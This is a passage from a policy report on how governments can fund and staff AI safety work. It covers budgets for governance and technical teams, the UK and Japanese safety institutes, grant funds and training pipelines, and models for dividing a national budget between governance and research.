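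Technical vacancies are easy to overlook when the total headcount is rising, as it was at the AI Office. A director should therefore compare how long technical and legal posts stay empty, and record why candidates withdraw or turn down offers. If most withdraw during a long selection process, shortening it may help more than raising salaries.

Secondment, the temporary loan of an employee from a company, university or ministry, can bring in knowledge that a government could not otherwise afford. It becomes risky when an AI company pays the person's salary and expects them back. The regulator is too dependent if only the borrowed engineer can run an important test, or if a case against the engineer's employer stops whenever the engineer has to step aside. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new enforcement posts. A smaller regulator can also borrow mainly from universities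 and other governments, keep company staff away from cases about their employer or its rivals, and have a permanent employee repeat their most important work.

Budget cuts do the most damage where only one person has a skill. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in any year and the team does not replace those who go. With one specialist, the chance that nobody can run a particular test after two years is

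1 − 0.8² = 36%.

With two specialists, the chance that both leave falls to 0.36², or about 13%, if their decisions are independent. A budget cut can remove both at once, so the team also needs written instructions that a newcomer could follow. Expiring contracts and a freeze on replacing people who leave are early signs of trouble. In the US, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues for rebuilding the government's expertise now.

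The EU's contracts create the same problem more slowly. People the AI Office hires in 2027 will have to leave by 2033 unless they get another kind of post, and those who leave will take what they have learned about each developer with them.

### A first-year team of ten

The budget below is for a country that already has regulators with some relevant powers and is drafting a law to fill the gaps. Salaries are set at the lowest step of each grade on the July 2025 EU scale, using the rates Fusion for Energy publishes for temporary staff. "AD" marks an administrator's grade. Non-salary costs are estimates.

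| Item | Posts | Assumption | First-year cost (€ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the team | 1 | AD10 | 137 |
| Chief technical adviser | 1 | AD12 | 175 |
| Technical advisers | 2 | AD8 | 214 |
| Legislative drafter | 1 | AD8 | 107 |
| Investigator | 1 | AD8 | 107 |
| Standards specialist | 1 | AD7 | 95 |
| Diplomat | 1 | AD7 | 95 |
| Lawyer for guidance | 1 | Contract grade 14 | 60 |
| Operations specialist | 1 | Contract grade 13 | 53 |
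| Pensions, insurance and allowances | – | 30% of salaries | 313 |
| Office, equipment and recruitment | – | €15,000 per person | 150 |
| AI models, computing and outside testers | – | Small tests of systems in public use | 300 |
| Outside legal advice | – | One disputed case or difficult bill | 150 |
| Travel | – | Standards meetings and negotiations | 80 |
| Reserve | – | 10% of the above | 204 |
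| **Total** | **10** | | **2,240** |

The team would therefore cost about €2.2 million in its first full year. It could draft a law, write guidance, handle a few investigations under existing powers and represent the country abroad. It would not be able to test unreleased frontier models, because that requires secure facilities and many more engineers.

The chief technical adviser earns more than the head of the team because the AI Office had the most trouble filling its technical leadership posts. The country should hire the adviser, the drafter and the operations specialist first. It can hire the investigator last, but should do so in time for them to read the draft law and point out where a company could refuse to answer.

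The first year will cost less because hiring ten people takes time. If posts stay empty for three months on average, the government saves about €340,000 in pay and related costs. A country whose public salaries are half the EU's would still need about €1.5 million, since travel and computing cost much the same everywhere.

Doubling the salaries of the three technical staff would add about €560,000, or a quarter of the budget, which is less than a finance ministry might fear. The doubled salaries would still be far below what a leading AI company pays, but they could be enough for someone who already wants to work in government.

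## Building and staffing the technical side

Most governance work has to happen in or near the state, because it relies on the state's powers. Technical alignment research can happen almost anywhere, so a government can run its own laboratory, give grants, create university posts or support independent non-profits.

| Route | Cost | Speed | Models and computing power | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
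| Government laboratory | About £2.7 million a year for ten people; £66 million for the UK institute | About a year to build a small team | Best chance of testing unreleased models; priority on public computers | Ministers and the director |
| Grant fund | £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus staff to select and advise | Two to seven months to choose projects | Mostly open-weight models and donated computing credits | The funder sets the questions, researchers the methods |
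| University posts | Up to £200,000 per doctoral student; about £5 million a year for a large laboratory | Several years | Open-weight models and public computers | Mostly professors |
| Independent non-profit | From about $60,000 per researcher in Tokyo to several times that in Berkeley | Months, if the founders are ready | Whatever it can buy or negotiate | Founders and their main donors |

### The UK institute as a laboratory

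By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to its parent ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). The institute's budget is £66 million a year (AISI, *About*). In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the institute spends that over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60%.

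AISI's *Expression of Interest* lists technical salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The institute pays the higher salaries by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so an extra pound of allowance costs the taxpayer less than an extra pound of salary. Another government could copy this method without changing its pay scales for other civil servants.

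Technical applicants to AISI send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. AISI offers visas to foreign technical recruits (*Careers*), but some posts require security vetting. The middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A government that wants foreign experts should therefore put as much of the research as it can in posts that don't need vetting.

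The institute has priority access to public computers in a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, though other researchers use them too. It also tests models before their release, which is the main advantage of a government laboratory over the other routes. This access depends on developers' cooperation, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request interrupted the institute's main work, and access returned after 17 days. A laboratory needs some projects on open-weight models that can continue during such a gap.

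Ministers control what a government laboratory studies, and they also want its scientists' advice. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, describes the effect on his work in *Reflections on AISI*. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 20% concerned alignment and 80% covered everything else, including most of the institute's research teams. A government benefits greatly from such a scientist's advice, but it should not count the scientist as a full-time alignment researcher.

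The institute has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott. By November 2026, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Irving left with members of the alignment team to help found a non-profit, first called Sequent and now Resolution.

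### The Alignment Project as a grant fund

A grant fund can reach people who would never join a government laboratory. The UK institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

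Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor on its plan and budget before outside experts and a moderation board made the final assessment.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another grant went to economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying how rules, incentives and what an AI system can remember might keep it under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. A new institute could not have hired most of these researchers, but grants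 let it pay for some of their time.

The selection took longer than planned. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* scheduled decisions for November 2025, 14 to 16 weeks after applications opened. The public announcement came in February 2026, after about 29 weeks, though successful applicants may have heard earlier. Smaller grants can be decided faster. The institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and the steps in AISI's *Grants* add up to eight to ten weeks from application to decision.

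The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its progress. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new non-profit with no savings may be unable to pay its first salaries. The institute can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. A country that wants new groups to apply should normally pay them in advance.

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer, but it has not taken place. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The cause is unclear, but the departures to Resolution may have contributed, since the alignment team had run the fund. A researcher who turned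 down another job to prepare for the second round would have been worse off for trusting the timetable.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it could easily overstretch them. The Alignment Project shows how much staff time funding might take. If each sponsor gave a shortlisted team one day a week for the planned four weeks, the 101 teams, 41 of which received no grant, would have taken about 400 working days, or nearly two years of one expert's time.

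Canada divides the work differently. When it launched its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, it gave research led by outside investigators to CIFAR, a Toronto research organisation that already ran much of the country's AI research programme, and government-directed projects to the National Research Council. CIFAR knows how to run academic reviews, so the institute's own staff can spend more time on science. But the people choosing the grants are further from the officials who will use the results. CIFAR and the Canadian institute also support the British fund, so Canada does not have to build a second selection system for the same applicants.

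### What company money does to independence

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough to fund about twelve projects at the average grant size. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

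But the institute also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it depends on their goodwill for this. A director who wants to publish an embarrassing result now has to consider whether it could jeopardize access to the next model and funding for the next grant round. No public evidence shows that a company has influenced the choice of projects, and the institute sets the research goals. The funders do have some say over terms, because for-profit applicants must accept extra conditions that the coalition's members require. Some private funders may also invest in applicants' companies.

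The more likely harm is that company support will skew which subjects get funded. A fund that wants a company to renew its support may choose research on new training methods, which the company could use, over a replication that might show the company's last safety paper was wrong. A funder looking only for improper pressure on individual decisions would miss this.

A government can reduce the problem by taking company money several years in advance, giving donors no vote on projects and letting every grantee publish without a donor's approval. It should also pay for tests of the donors' own models entirely from public funds. It can check which projects would stop if the largest company left, and should take over the cost of any that the regulator relies on.

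Donations in kind deserve the same scrutiny. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits cost the companies less to provide than their list price, and researchers who build their methods around one company's models may find it hard to switch.

### University posts and independent non-profits

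University posts are the slowest route, but they produce the supervisors that all the other routes need. Britain has not created a large set of alignment professorships, so the best recent guide to cost is a general AI programme. *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* announced up to £60 million over six years for two university laboratories, or about £5 million a year each. Each laboratory must spend £2 million of its share on hiring at least ten doctoral students, or at most £200,000 per student.

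The government originally planned one laboratory with £40 million. It will now fund two, with up to £30 million each. Two laboratories can try different ideas, and if one fails, the other can continue. Funding two is riskier for a small country, which may have only one person able to lead such a group.

Professors mostly choose their own subjects, which protects a long project from a change of minister. But a professor hired to work on alignment can drift towards whatever journals and companies reward. A government can put alignment in the job description and review the post after five years, but closer control would drive away the people it most wants. A student's thesis should not depend on an unreleased model, since the company could withdraw access halfway through.

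Non-profits can grow much faster. FAR.AI, founded in July 2022, had more than 30 staff and had produced over 40 papers by the time it advertised for a *Research Scientist*. It can pay researchers without fitting them into university or ministry pay grades.

Resolution, a new organisation, shows how much a donor can change the market. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. That is almost exactly as much as the extra £120 million for the British institute, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted to $161 million in October. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the organisation's pay as well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, but below the share awards at leading AI companies. Resolution will have a large base in Berkeley and some remote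 staff, including in London.

Irving and colleagues can now concentrate on alignment theory and on small and medium-sized experiments, but the British government has lost advisers and supervisors. That loss is partly offset if some of them stay in London and remain available to advise officials. The freedom that attracts founders to a non-profit also makes it an unreliable substitute for official expertise, because its main donor can change its mind and no minister can order it to examine a model at short notice before a decision.

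A middle power will usually do best to combine a small official team with outside grants. The team keeps enough expertise in government to judge research, and the grants pay for work on subjects the team has no time to study. A large laboratory makes sense only for a country that can offer developers something in return for access, as Britain does with expert testing.

### Japan's unspent advantage

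Japan has given its official institute a large budget, while people outside government struggle to get funding for even a year's salary. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours examining the finances of Japanese AI safety organisations and researchers. Koskinen reports that supplementary budgets gave the institute ¥380 million for the 2024 fiscal year and ¥8.8 billion, about $56 million, for 2025.

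In April 2026, the institute had 31 staff, including people who also held other posts. Its new funding was about $1.8 million per staff member. The government wants 60 staff soon and about 200 eventually, but many current staff are on loan from companies and ministries. The institute has published testing guides and an open-source evaluation tool, but no evaluations of frontier models. It runs no grant programme, and other public research money goes through commissioned projects and computing subsidies that suit companies and consortia better than small non-profits.

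Most of the non-profits rely on volunteers. They held about 80 events in a year and taught a technical course. But people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only small sums for venues. Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent research for six months, found no funding and left the field, and thinks the true number is two to four times higher. The community's annual conference, which began in Tokyo, moved to Oxford in 2026.

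Koskinen estimates that the organisations could usefully employ about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027, and that they are about $2.1 million short. The estimate starts from an average mid-career researcher's salary of ¥6.5 million, or $40,000. Taxes, insurance and administration add 50%, for a total of $60,000. Entry-level research posts in the US pay about $80,000 to $110,000, and adding 30% gives roughly $105,000 to $140,000.

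Dividing the American figures by $60,000 gives 1.75 to 2.3, so Koskinen's claim that Japan is 1.8 to 2.3 times cheaper is arithmetically sound. But the comparison depends heavily on the exchange rate. If the yen rose from about 160 to 130 per dollar, the same Japanese post would cost $75,000, and Japan would be only 1.4 to 1.9 times cheaper. An average salary for all researchers may also be too low for experienced machine-learning engineers, who can work for technology companies in Tokyo.

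The total is harder to reconcile:

35 × $60,000 = $2.1 million, but

45 × $60,000 = $2.7 million.

The stated gap therefore matches the cost of the researchers alone. Koskinen built the total from estimates for each organisation, so the match may be a coincidence, and some of the ten other staff may be part-time or already have funding. A donor should ask about this before paying. The plan is designed for budgets from $1.5 million to $3.2 million, so it could still work with the extra $600,000. The $60,000 figure also excludes computing power, which would add $700,000 at even $20,000 per researcher.

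Koskinen acknowledges that the figures are estimates by an interested party, since AI Safety Tokyo could receive some of the money. The official institute's budget and staffing figures also come from Koskinen. A Japanese official could quickly confirm the institute's numbers, and a funder should ask for this before concluding that the institute is well funded and the volunteers are not.

Ajay, a research engineer in Tokyo, replied that Japan's first problem is the lack of a research strategy, and that money won't help until the country has one. Singapore has chosen testing and verification, so engineers know what they would work on there, but Ajay cannot say the same about Japan. Staff from Japan's institute rarely attend the international events where researchers compare plans, and a low cost of living won't persuade someone to leave a good job for a country that offers no clear career.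 Ajay asked Koskinen's group to identify the problems Japan is especially suited to solve before asking for funds.

Ajay has different interests. Ajay's employer has a contract with the Japanese institute and the Cabinet Office to build a system for evaluating frontier models, and Ajay teaches a technical safety course in Tokyo and works with a local research group. These ties give Ajay a close view of the institute and perhaps a reason to prefer a strategy built around evaluation. The contract also shows that some public money does reach people outside government, through companies.

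The evidence that strategy attracts people is thin. Ajay points out that FAR.AI opened its first foreign office in Singapore in the same month that Singapore published its new research priorities, but concedes that the priorities may not have led to the opening. Singapore also offers English-speaking workplaces and generous public funding, which may have attracted FAR.AI instead.

Still, Ajay's objection is a good argument against hiring 45 people at once. Without agreed subjects, ten organisations could each hire four people and leave most of them without a supervisor. Koskinen's problem is just as real, because writing a strategy and persuading officials take months of work that volunteers have not been able to do. A funder could address both concerns by starting with perhaps six people on two-year contracts, including two who can supervise research and one who can work with the ministries.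 This would cost about $360,000 a year at Koskinen's rate. The six would first choose two or three subjects, and the funder could pay for more researchers once experienced people had agreed to lead them.

Japan's institute could help by copying Canada and giving a fixed sum to an organisation that already reviews academic research, so it would not need to run its own grant programme. Even 4% of the ¥8.8 billion would be about $2.2 million, slightly more than the gap Koskinen describes.

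### From a short course to supervised research

A newcomer to technical alignment research usually starts with a reading course on the main ideas and then takes a practical one. ARENA, the best-known practical course, teaches people who can already program how to train models, examine their inner workings and test their behaviour. Its materials are public, so a local group can run it without writing its own curriculum. Ajay teaches it to more than 20 students in Tokyo, and the course has spread to Taipei and Hong Kong.

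A practical course shows whether someone can carry out an experiment but gives little evidence of whether they can choose a good one. Trainees therefore go on to a small project, often part-time, under an experienced researcher, and then to a full-time fellowship of a few months. After that, they look for a job or a doctoral place, where they may need another two or three years before they can lead a project.

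MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with established researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 46% who answered, 78% were working on alignment. The rate among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were. These alumni had also got through a competitive selection, so a country should expect a lower rate from a new national course.

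Many of them might have entered the field anyway. Let *c* be the cost of one training place, *p* the share of trainees who end up doing useful safety research, and *b* the share who would have done so without the programme. The cost of each additional researcher is

*c* / (*p* − *b*).

As an invented example, suppose a fellowship costs £40,000 per place and 60% of its trainees enter the field, but 30% of trainees would have done so anyway. The fellowship then adds three researchers for every ten places, at about £133,000 each. A cheap programme can therefore be poor value if many of its trainees would have entered the field without it. A doctoral place at £200,000 costs much more than a fellowship place, but the student also does several years of research for the money.

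The shortage of supervisors limits all of this. If a country has three people who can each guide four beginners, it has twelve places. If it trains 60 people a year on short courses, 48 of them will have to go abroad, work alone or give up. More short courses would only increase the number of people waiting for a supervisor, and the volunteers who leave Japan after six months seem to face the same shortage.

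A country can recruit supervisors faster than it can train them. It can pay part of a foreign expert's salary in return for a day a week with local researchers, or offer a five-year contract to bring an expert home from abroad. It can also recruit from neighbouring fields. Many of the Alignment Project's grants went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists who already knew how to run a research group and could ask an alignment specialist for advice. With similar support, a professor of cryptography could supervise students within a year.

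Supervisors also need protected time to train beginners. Three experts who spend half the week briefing ministers and reviewing grants can guide perhaps six beginners between them. A ministry that wants their advice should hire more experts or accept that it will train fewer people.

### Signs that a programme is failing

Unspent money is the easiest warning sign to spot. When an institute's budget grows more than twentyfold in a year, as the Japanese institute's did, it can easily grow faster than the institute can hire. Institutes usually respond by buying equipment or signing large contracts before the financial year ends. Parliament would do better to let the institute carry the money forward.

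If a laboratory has promised to spend half its time on alignment, the director should record how many hours scientists spend on it each month. Two months below half may mean that they were testing one important model, but six suggest that the laboratory has become a testing service.

Departures matter most when several people leave together. It is normal for one scientist to leave for a company, but when a chief scientist and several colleagues leave for the same new organisation, the laboratory may lose a whole subject, and its junior staff lose the people who were training them. Having a second specialist in the same subject helps little if both would join the same employer, so a director should avoid hiring both from one circle of colleagues. Exit interviews help only if somebody outside the laboratory's management reads them.

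When grant funds fail, the failure tends to be harder to notice. Applicants learn which words the funder likes and relabel existing projects, such as making chatbots more accurate, as alignment research. Reviewers can ask what the team would do without the grant. If it would do the same work more slowly, the grant mostly speeds up that work.

The organisers of a training programme should trace all its graduates, including those who ignore surveys. If the best graduates have all left the country, the programme may need better local work to offer them. If they are still moving from one six-month grant to the next, they probably need longer contracts.

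Counting papers can hide all these faults. Evaluators learn more by asking whether another group has repeated a result, whether a developer or regulator has used it, and whether the team has ever published a failure. A group that reports only successes over three years is either choosing very easy problems or not reporting its failures.

### A first-year technical team of ten

The budget below is for a small government laboratory that studies alignment on open-weight models and advises officials on other people's results. Technical salaries are the midpoints of the British institute's pay bands, and pension contributions follow the institute's rules. National insurance is 15% of each person's pay above £5,000. The other figures are estimates.

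| Item | Posts | Assumption | First-year cost (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research director | 1 | Level 7, £145,000 | 145 |
| Senior scientists | 2 | Level 6, £130,000 each | 260 |
| Research scientists | 2 | Level 5, £110,000 each | 220 |
| Research engineers | 2 | Level 4, £90,000 each | 180 |
| Security and computing engineer | 1 | Level 5 | 110 |
| Junior researcher | 1 | Level 3, £70,000 | 70 |
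| Operations manager | 1 | £55,000 | 55 |
| Employer's pension contributions | – | 28.97% of base pay | 173 |
| Employer's national insurance | – | As above | 149 |
| Rented processors | – | 32 at £2 an hour, all year | 561 |
| Use of commercial AI models | – | £100 per working day for nine technical staff | 198 |
| Office, equipment and recruitment | – | £15,000 per person | 150 |
| Outside replication and visiting supervisors | – | Several short contracts | 100 |
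| Travel | – | Conferences and visits to other institutes | 50 |
| Reserve | – | 10% of the above | 242 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **2,663** |

At €1.15 to the pound, the total is about €3.1 million, compared with €2.2 million for the governance team of ten. Computing and the use of AI models account for most of the difference. Thirty-two processors are too few to retrain the largest open-weight models, so most training experiments would need smaller ones. The allowance for commercial models is about one-eighteenth of what OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day. A country with a suitable public supercomputer could save most of the £561,000 if the team did not have to wait weeks for its turn.

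The first hires should be the director and one senior scientist, because good applicants will want to know who they would work with. The security engineer has to start before anyone runs an AI agent that can attack other computers. The junior researcher can wait until a senior colleague has a project ready and a few hours each week to supervise it.

Pay, pensions and national insurance come to about £1.36 million, or $1.8 million. At Koskinen's rate, ten people in Tokyo would cost $600,000. A country with lower salaries could afford a larger team, but it should budget separately for the director and senior scientists, who can find work in London or Berkeley. If it can fill only one of those three posts, it should start with four or five people and spend the rest of the first year's money on grants and visiting supervisors.

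## Setting the split, with worked examples

Once a funder knows roughly what each kind of team costs, it can decide how much to spend on each. That decision depends partly on whether governance and technical work replace each other in that country or make each other more useful.

### Substitutes and complements

Governance and technical work are substitutes when more of one reduces the benefit of adding to the other. Suppose a hospital's AI agent would make 100 dangerous prescribing errors a year. A better training method would halve that number. If a rule required a pharmacist to approve every prescription, the pharmacist would catch 80% of the errors. The training method would protect patients from 50 errors a year without the rule, but only 10 with it, because the pharmacist would have caught the other 40.

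Governance and technical research are complements when more of one increases the benefit of adding to the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, each of which could secretly break it. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a cheat would need less time to reach the frontier at which development paused, and monitoring has to become more intensive. In the paper's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. It can hold for 25.5 months if both sides also do matching safety research that the other can verify, and for 31.8 months if engineers halve the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to agree at all. The treaty therefore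 depends on the engineers' work, which has little value here unless diplomats negotiate a treaty.

### What formal models add

Most published models concern the race between AI developers, but they help show when safety research needs rules alongside it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a safety breakthrough also lets companies build riskier systems to beat their rivals. Competition can cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit. The benefit survives if companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they have no room to take more risk.

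Gan (2026) quantifies this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the example, three companies race through a final stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 66%.

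In Gan's model, a common limit on the pace would cut the risk to about 6%, but the final stage would take 69 months. If governments accepted a delay of at most a year, the risk would still be 47%, though the limit would reduce it more than the research would. The limit reduces the risk only because researchers keep learning during the delay. If they learned nothing, slowing down would increase the risk, since dangerous systems would be in use for longer. Under the stricter limit, making research more productive lowers the risk by only about one percentage point.

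Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about research. In their model, two companies can watch each other and pause or resume at any time, whereas in Gan's each company picks one pace for the whole period. Faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, because a company that pauses doesn't have to wait as long. But the companies may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. Restraint is also harder when companies can hide their progress, which is a reason to fund testing and disclosure.

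The models give different predictions about what happens if one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that companies shift resources from safety to speed when there are more competitors. According to the University of Chicago's summary of their work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals also slow down if one company credibly commits to safety. Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the commercial prize, and that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. A government that hosts one developer should therefore be cautious about restraining it alone. There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simulated race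 chose unsafe development more often, though companies may behave differently.

For a country that mainly buys AI, models of regulation along the supply chain are more relevant. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules binding only the firms that adapt an AI model can make the final product less safe, possibly because the developer leaves more of the safety work to those firms. Well-placed rules on both the developer and the adapting firms avoid this. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), by contrast, moderate rules on the final product lead the developer to invest more in safety, though very strict ones may drive it out of the market. A small country's rules will probably not change how much a global developer invests in safety. A large group of buyers could change it, so they should ask for evidence of safety from the developer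 as well as from the hospital or bank using the product.

### An allocation model with invented numbers

None of these models divides a national budget, but a much simpler one can show what the division depends on. Let *g* and *t* be a country's new yearly spending on governance and technical work, in millions of dollars. Their combined value is

*a* · ln(1 + *g*/*g₀*) + *b* · ln(1 + *t*/*t₀*).

Here *g₀* is the governance effort already serving the country, and *t₀* is the world's technical effort that the country can already use. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each kind of work matters. The logarithms make each extra dollar worth less than the one before.

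With a total budget *B*, the best split makes the last dollar equally valuable on both sides:

*a* / (*g₀* + *g*) = *b* / (*t₀* + *t*).

Replacing *t* with *B* − *g* gives

*g* = [*a*(*B* + *t₀*) − *b* · *g₀*] / (*a* + *b*).

If the answer is below zero, the country spends nothing new on governance, and if it is above *B*, it spends everything on governance.

The examples use *a* = 1, *b* = 10 and *t₀* = 200. These numbers are invented, although the $200 million for *t₀* is close to what the 600 technical workers in the 2025 headcount would cost at the rates in the previous section. Because *b* is ten times *a*, doubling the technical effort available to the country is worth ten times as much as doubling its governance effort.

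| Country | Budget *B* | Existing governance *g₀* | New governance spending | New technical spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy adopter | 20 | 2 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Research hub | 80 | 20 | 7.3 | 72.7 |
| Almost no field | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The adopter spends most of its money on governance even though *b* is much larger than *a*, because its first technical dollar adds little to the $200 million that others already spend, while its first governance dollar adds a lot to the $2 million at home. With these weights, governance is the better use of money until the country's total governance effort reaches $20 million. The adopter spends $18 million to reach that level, then puts one-eleventh of its remaining $2 million into governance. The hub is already at $20 million, so it puts one-eleventh of its whole budget into governance. The country with almost no field never gets near $20 million,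 so governance remains the better use of its whole budget.

These answers are much less precise than they look. If *b* is 20 instead of 10, the adopter's best governance spending falls from $18.2 million to about $8.6 million, and nobody can measure *b* well enough to choose between those values. But a compromise of $13 million for governance and $7 million for technical work gets the adopter at least 97% of the best possible value in both cases.

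The model also leaves out the gains from combining the two kinds of work. These can be represented by adding the term 10 · ln(1 + *g*/*g₀*) · ln(1 + *t*/*t₀*), which rewards a country for having both. When *b* is 10, this lowers the adopter's best governance spending to about $9.5 million, which is another reason to prefer the compromise.

The formula assumes that every dollar is useful, but a team may achieve nothing until it has three or four people, and the country may not be able to find them. It also leaves out uncertainty about whether a project will work at all. A funder should use the formula to see which assumptions change its decision, and then check whether it can hire the people that decision requires.

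### From money to posts

At the costs given in the two previous sections, a governance post needs about $260,000 a year and a technical post about $360,000, including overheads and some computing. The table shows a possible number of posts at the end of each year. For the poorest country, we assume much lower local pay.

| Country | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy adopter | 12 governance, 3 technical | 30 governance, 10 technical | 50 governance, 19 technical |
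| Research hub | 10 governance, 25 technical, 20 grants | 20 governance, 45 technical, 40 grants | 28 governance, 60 technical, 50 grants |
| Almost no field | 2 governance | 4 governance | 6 governance |

**The wealthy adopter** follows the compromise split of $13 million and $7 million. In the first year, a central team changes the government's purchasing terms and adds AI to existing incident reports. The technical group starts with a leader and two colleagues, who choose one subject they can study on open-weight models, such as how to supervise AI agents.

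Most of the second year's governance posts should go to the regulators of hospitals, banks and cybersecurity. About fifteen of the eventual fifty posts should go to engineers who test systems before public bodies use them, and these engineers are counted here as governance staff.

The government should fill the last twenty governance posts only if the first thirty have changed something, for example by getting a hospital to fix or reject an unsafe system. Even if the government filled each year's posts on the first day of that year, it would spend only about $35 million of the $60 million available over three years. It should therefore be able to carry money forward, or spend some of it on grants and shared testing abroad.

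**The research hub.** The hub's $72.7 million would pay for about 200 technical posts, a third of the world total in the 2025 count. No country could recruit that many good researchers in three years. A more realistic plan would spend about $22 million on a government laboratory of 60 people, $30 million on 50 grants averaging $600,000, and about $21 million on university posts, visiting supervisors and computing.

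Grants can start in the first year because existing research groups can use the money at once. The laboratory should hire supervisors before junior staff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to begin quickly, because safety knowledge gained early also protects against the more capable systems that come later. However, its model concerns one company's computing power, and a rushed grant round could fund weak research. The first round should favour teams that already have a good plan and need only money.

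The hub may also be asked to subsidise a domestic developer with a reputation for caution. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies do not reliably increase safety when the favoured company is only slightly more cautious than its rivals. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, however, subsidies for safety work increase developers' investment in it. The hub should therefore pay for specific safety projects and make the results public.

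The 28 governance posts would negotiate access to models, draft the legal powers that the laboratory lacks and turn its findings into advice. The hub should put $30 million of new spending into governance if *b* is 5, and none if *b* is 20. Since it cannot know which value is right, it should keep its first grants short so that it can move money later.

**The country with almost no field.** Six staff at $60,000 each would cost $360,000 a year. The rest of the $1 million could pay for training ($150,000), a share of a regional institute ($250,000), travel and outside advice ($140,000), and a reserve ($100,000).

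The first two officials should work in a ministry or regulator that already has some relevant powers. In the first year, they need to find out which AI systems the government uses, agree on who to call when one causes harm, and learn enough to question a supplier. They can also run a small course for officials, engineers and students. In the second year, the country adds two people and begins work with its neighbours. In the third year, it can send a promising student to a supervisor abroad, on a contract that includes paid work at home afterwards.

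People who have started AI safety groups in low- and middle-income countries advise others to begin with this kind of modest training. Organisers should get criticism from experienced people early and build a track record before they approach senior politicians. A minister who hears an amateurish first presentation may dismiss the subject and listen to another interest group instead. Training can backfire if graduates take jobs making AI more capable.

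This advice doesn't fit a government perfectly, because a ministry doesn't need to earn an introduction to government officials. A slow start is also risky, since companies and other lobby groups may shape the country's first AI law before any safety specialist is ready. The two officials should therefore comment on a bill if one appears, while the new community group waits until it has more experience. Stable pay matters for both the officials and the group, because many young people in poorer countries help support their families. Two-year contracts would keep more of them than a larger number of short contracts.

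### Pooling with other countries

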